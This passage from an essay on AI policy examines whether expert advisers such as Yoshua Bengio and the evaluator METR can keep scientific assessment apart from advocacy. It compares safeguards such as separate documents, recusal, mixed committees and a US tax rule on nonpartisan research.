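Readers may not notice the rule anyway. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* reports that the panel "calls for" more investment in AI for neglected languages. A summary by IISD, a sustainable development institute, likewise describes the *International AI Safety Report* as recommending several layers of risk management. Readers can easily mistake a list of methods that experts consider useful for advice to use them.

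### Yoshua Bengio's two roles

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for helping develop the methods behind modern AI, now campaigns for limits on it. He has often switched between honest broker and issue advocate within days. On 15 October 2025, Bengio (2025) used his social media account to introduce an update to the *International AI Safety Report*. A week later he used the same account to promote a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public supports it. According to TIME (2025), he also signed a call for international "red lines" on AI.

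He made his strongest appeal in October 2026, three months after he presented the UN report. In an open letter titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) asked researchers at the leading companies to consider whether they were helping to push humanity towards the brink. He rejected the argument that American companies have to stay ahead of China, and wrote that the world needs to slow down. He acknowledged that people inside the companies have information and resources that outsiders lack.

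Officials should know that Bengio has another interest, LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025 that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. In his letter, he told readers that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, that he had a plan to secure billions more, and that organisations like his lacked time and "people like you". A researcher who took his advice to leave a company might therefore come to work for him. Germany is also a donor to the UN panel. He was open about all this, and his worry about AI probably led him to found LawZero. But governments that read his reports and conclude that AI is dangerous have more reason to fund his alternative.

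Bengio's public critics have mostly attacked his campaigning. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that Bengio and other prominent figures were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research. Days later the British government announced that Bengio would chair the first safety report. Someone who agrees with LeCun could object that a campaigner can't be trusted to summarise the evidence on his own cause. The reporters in July, by contrast, pressed him about his refusal to recommend anything.

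Bengio's letter contains a better argument against his position than LeCun offers. To his credit, Bengio admits that for years he engaged in motivated reasoning, believing that the dangers were remote so that he could keep doing the work he loved. But if his preferences could distort his view of the evidence then, they could also distort it now that he has committed his career and reputation to the opposite view. When one person is responsible for both truth and preferences, keeping them in separate documents doesn't stop that person's preferences from affecting what they believe is true.

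### Whether his campaigning shows in the reports

The difference in tone is easy to see. When the UN report came out, its co-chairs also published a personal message. Their message and Bengio's letter are both much stronger than the report:

| Text | Wording | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| UN report, executive summary | The gap between AI's abilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" | Something is possible |
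| Co-chairs' personal message | The race is leading to "risks whose magnitude is grossly underestimated" | Other people's estimates are too low |
| Bengio's letter | "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable" | A value judgment |

An official who disagrees with the third statement can still use the first. In this respect, the separation worked.

Other details count against the idea that Bengio slants the reports. Both executive summaries describe large benefits from AI. The safety report's summary says that AI progress could plausibly slow, continue steadily or accelerate dramatically before 2030. It also warns that governments can act too early and get stuck with measures that don't work. The UN summary cites a study in which the length of task that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. Someone who wanted to alarm governments would instead have cited the British government's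 figures, which imply a doubling about every three months.

Some choices do favour the concerns Bengio campaigns on. The first safety report also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the second left these out to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems. In his foreword, Bengio explains that the narrower scope followed extensive consultation and avoids duplicating the UN panel's work. That is a reasonable division of labour, but it means the report he chairs alone is about the dangers that worry him most.

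Both reports describe an "evidence dilemma". The safety report warns that governments may choose badly if they act too early and may leave people exposed if they wait. The UN summary mentions only the risk of waiting, that it may be too late by the time the evidence exists. It also stresses that science cannot guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. Aircraft and medicines have no guarantee of safety either, so the lack of one is decisive only for someone who, like Bengio, accepts no risk of catastrophe. An official who would accept a 1% risk needs to know whether the actual risk is higher than that.

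None of this proves that Bengio influenced the wording. The UN panel has 40 members, and any of them could have written those sentences. A fairer test would give specialists each claim with its cited evidence, without naming the report or its chair, and ask whether the claim is too strong or too weak. If most of the errors they found made AI look more dangerous, the reports would be biased, whoever caused it.

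The two reports are also less independent than they look. Bengio leads or co-leads both, and Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the UN panel and are senior advisers to the safety report. Experts on AI are scarce, so some overlap is inevitable, but an official who finds the same conclusion in both reports should not count it as two separate opinions.

### METR's investigations and its views on policy

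METR measures what AI models can do and investigates incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, and its president has asked the Senate to make companies disclose more. Its measurements leave the least room for personal views, because other researchers can repeat them or examine the tasks. Its investigations leave more room, because METR's staff decide which records to ask for and how to describe what the agents were trying to do.

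An investigator can also make recommendations without losing the trust of the people it investigates. The US National Transportation Safety Board determines the probable cause of every airline crash in the country and recommends changes, which it can't impose because another agency writes the rules. Its recommendations follow from particular findings, so a reader who doubts that a faulty valve caused a crash knows which recommendation to doubt. METR's request for disclosure similarly follows from how little access its investigators had to OpenAI. The senators could see that disclosure would also make METR's own work easier.

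Individual staff can be harder to separate from their opinions. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, announced that he would soon join METR. He expects AI companies to expose the public to greater danger than ever before, and thinks humanity may not survive the arrival of AI agents smarter than any person. METR could keep him out of any investigation of Anthropic, his former employer, but his opinion of the industry would still apply to every other company METR evaluates.

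METR would have trouble replacing such people with neutral ones. Few people understand these systems well enough to investigate them, and most of those who do have formed a view of the danger. METR can publish its evidence and let people with other views check it. When companies insist on keeping records confidential, outsiders can't check much, so an investigator's reputation for fairness matters more.

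### Asking a conference for a consensus

Bommasani thinks that AI policy has plenty of research and at least one good summary of it, the *International AI Safety Report*, but no process for working out what scientists agree on. He wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to provide one. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in person in 2024, so the conference could include far more researchers than a panel of 40.

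He suggests trying a standing group that works on disputed questions all year, invited conference papers that try to resolve disagreements, and conference debates with surveys before and afterwards. He would also borrow the IPCC's use of reasoned discussion instead of votes and its standard vocabulary for uncertainty.

His examples are close to a science arbiter's work. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them using methods that reflect the "state of the art", and NeurIPS could tell regulators which methods qualify and what they cost. It could also compare ways of deciding which developers a law should cover. Lawmakers would still decide how much burden to impose.

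Bommasani answers two objections. Some researchers would say that the conference should stay out of policy, but he points out that its reviewers already help decide which findings are credible. Others think AI researchers disagree too much. He replies that climate scientists once disagreed strongly too, and that opponents can often agree on what to measure even when they expect different results.

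The conference's dependence on the AI industry is a bigger problem. Companies help to pay for NeurIPS and employ many of the people who attend and run it. Bommasani acknowledges this and believes the conference could manage it with conflict-of-interest rules like those it uses for reviewing papers. Those rules stop reviewers from judging their close colleagues' work, but they would help little in deciding which evaluations the law should require, because every company's staff would have an interest in the answer. A survey that reported the answers of company staff and other researchers separately would at least show whether the two groups disagreed.

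### A tax rule that allows conclusions

The IPCC and the UN panel forbid recommendations. American tax law takes a more permissive approach to charities, a category that includes many nonprofit research organisations. It limits how much they can spend on lobbying, but it does not count "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research" as lobbying, even if the study takes a position on a bill. The charity has to meet three main conditions:

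- The study gives a full and fair exposition of the relevant facts, so that readers can form an independent opinion.
- The charity doesn't distribute it only to people on one side.
- The study doesn't directly urge readers to take action on the bill, for instance by contacting their legislators.

A forecasting charity could therefore publish a study that puts the risk of an AI disaster at 10%, reports that many good forecasters put it below 1%, compares licensing with two other laws, and concludes that Congress should pass the licensing bill. If the study also gave a senator's telephone number and asked readers to call, the exception would no longer apply. A separate exception lets charities advise a legislative committee that has asked in writing for help.

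This is a legal version of the open advocate who also does part of a broker's work. It suits forecasters who think hiding their conclusions would be dishonest, and it gives officials who disagree with a conclusion something they can use.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as full and fair. In 1980 a federal appeals court considered the same phrase in another part of the tax rules, after the tax authority had refused to treat a feminist newspaper as a charity. The judges found the phrase too vague because it let officials favour views they liked. The authority later adopted a test of method, under which officials check whether much of the material lacks factual support, distorts the facts, relies on inflammatory language or ignores what its audience would need to understand the subject. An official could apply the same test to a forecaster on either side of the debate about AI.

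The rule applies to each study separately, so without breaking it a charity could commission four fair studies of a licensing law and publish only the one that favoured the law. Readers would need to know about the other three.

### Comparing the safeguards

Each of these arrangements fails in a different way:

| Safeguard | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate documents | The UN report and the co-chairs' personal message | People read only the more dramatic one |
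| Separate staff | Drafters who answer to the UN panel and not to UN officials | The same chair still directs the work |
| Labelled statements | Pachauri speaking "as a human being" | Journalists leave out the label |
| Recusal | An investigator who stays away from a former employer | It doesn't work for views about a whole industry |
| Mixed committee | Sceptics and worried researchers writing together | Whoever chooses the members can tilt the result |

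Publishing separate documents takes little effort, but the UN's two documents are not very clearly separated. The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* links to Bengio and Ressa's personal message directly below the report. A United Nations press release (2026) quotes Ressa, as co-chair, calling the risks "too high", which is a judgment about how much risk to accept. The message would look more personal if they had published it on their own websites a month later.

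Labels that show which role someone is speaking in are just as easy to lose. At the July briefing, Ressa introduced one remark with the words "This is me speaking not as a panel chair". But Kawamori (2026), in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*, identifies her only by her role on the panel when she says that AI needs a multilateral solution and that the United Nations could provide it. That is a policy view, and a government that prefers to regulate AI without other countries could fairly complain that the panel's co-chair had rejected its position.

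A mixed committee does more to protect a report's content. The writers of the safety report include Sayash Kapoor, who thinks estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, and Stephen Casper, who has warned that demands for evidence can delay regulation. Arvind Narayanan and Geoffrey Hinton, who disagree about how dangerous AI is, are senior advisers. Any of them could object publicly if the text misrepresented the evidence.

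The earlier example of ten forecasters, whose median estimate is 4%, shows the limits of this protection. If the most worried forecaster raises their estimate from 50% to 90% to influence the result, the median stays at 4%. But if an organiser replaces the two least worried forecasters with two who say 20%, the median rises to 12.5%. Biased selection can therefore distort a committee's estimate much more than one member's exaggeration, so it is safer for someone other than a campaigning chair to choose the members. At the UN, the Secretary-General recommends the panel's members and the General Assembly appoints them.

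The more judgment the neutral role involves, the more an adviser needs to keep it separate from advocacy. Someone who measures the length of tasks that AI can complete can campaign for almost anything if others can repeat the measurement. The chair of an assessment helps decide which risks to cover, which studies to trust and how to word the summary, and readers can't easily check those decisions. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the safety report, though its disclaimer says it doesn't necessarily represent his views.

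Bengio could reduce the problem without giving up either role. The safety report has a chapter on loss of control, the main danger in his open letter. He could give the final decision on that chapter to two colleagues who disagree about the danger, and disclose this in the report.
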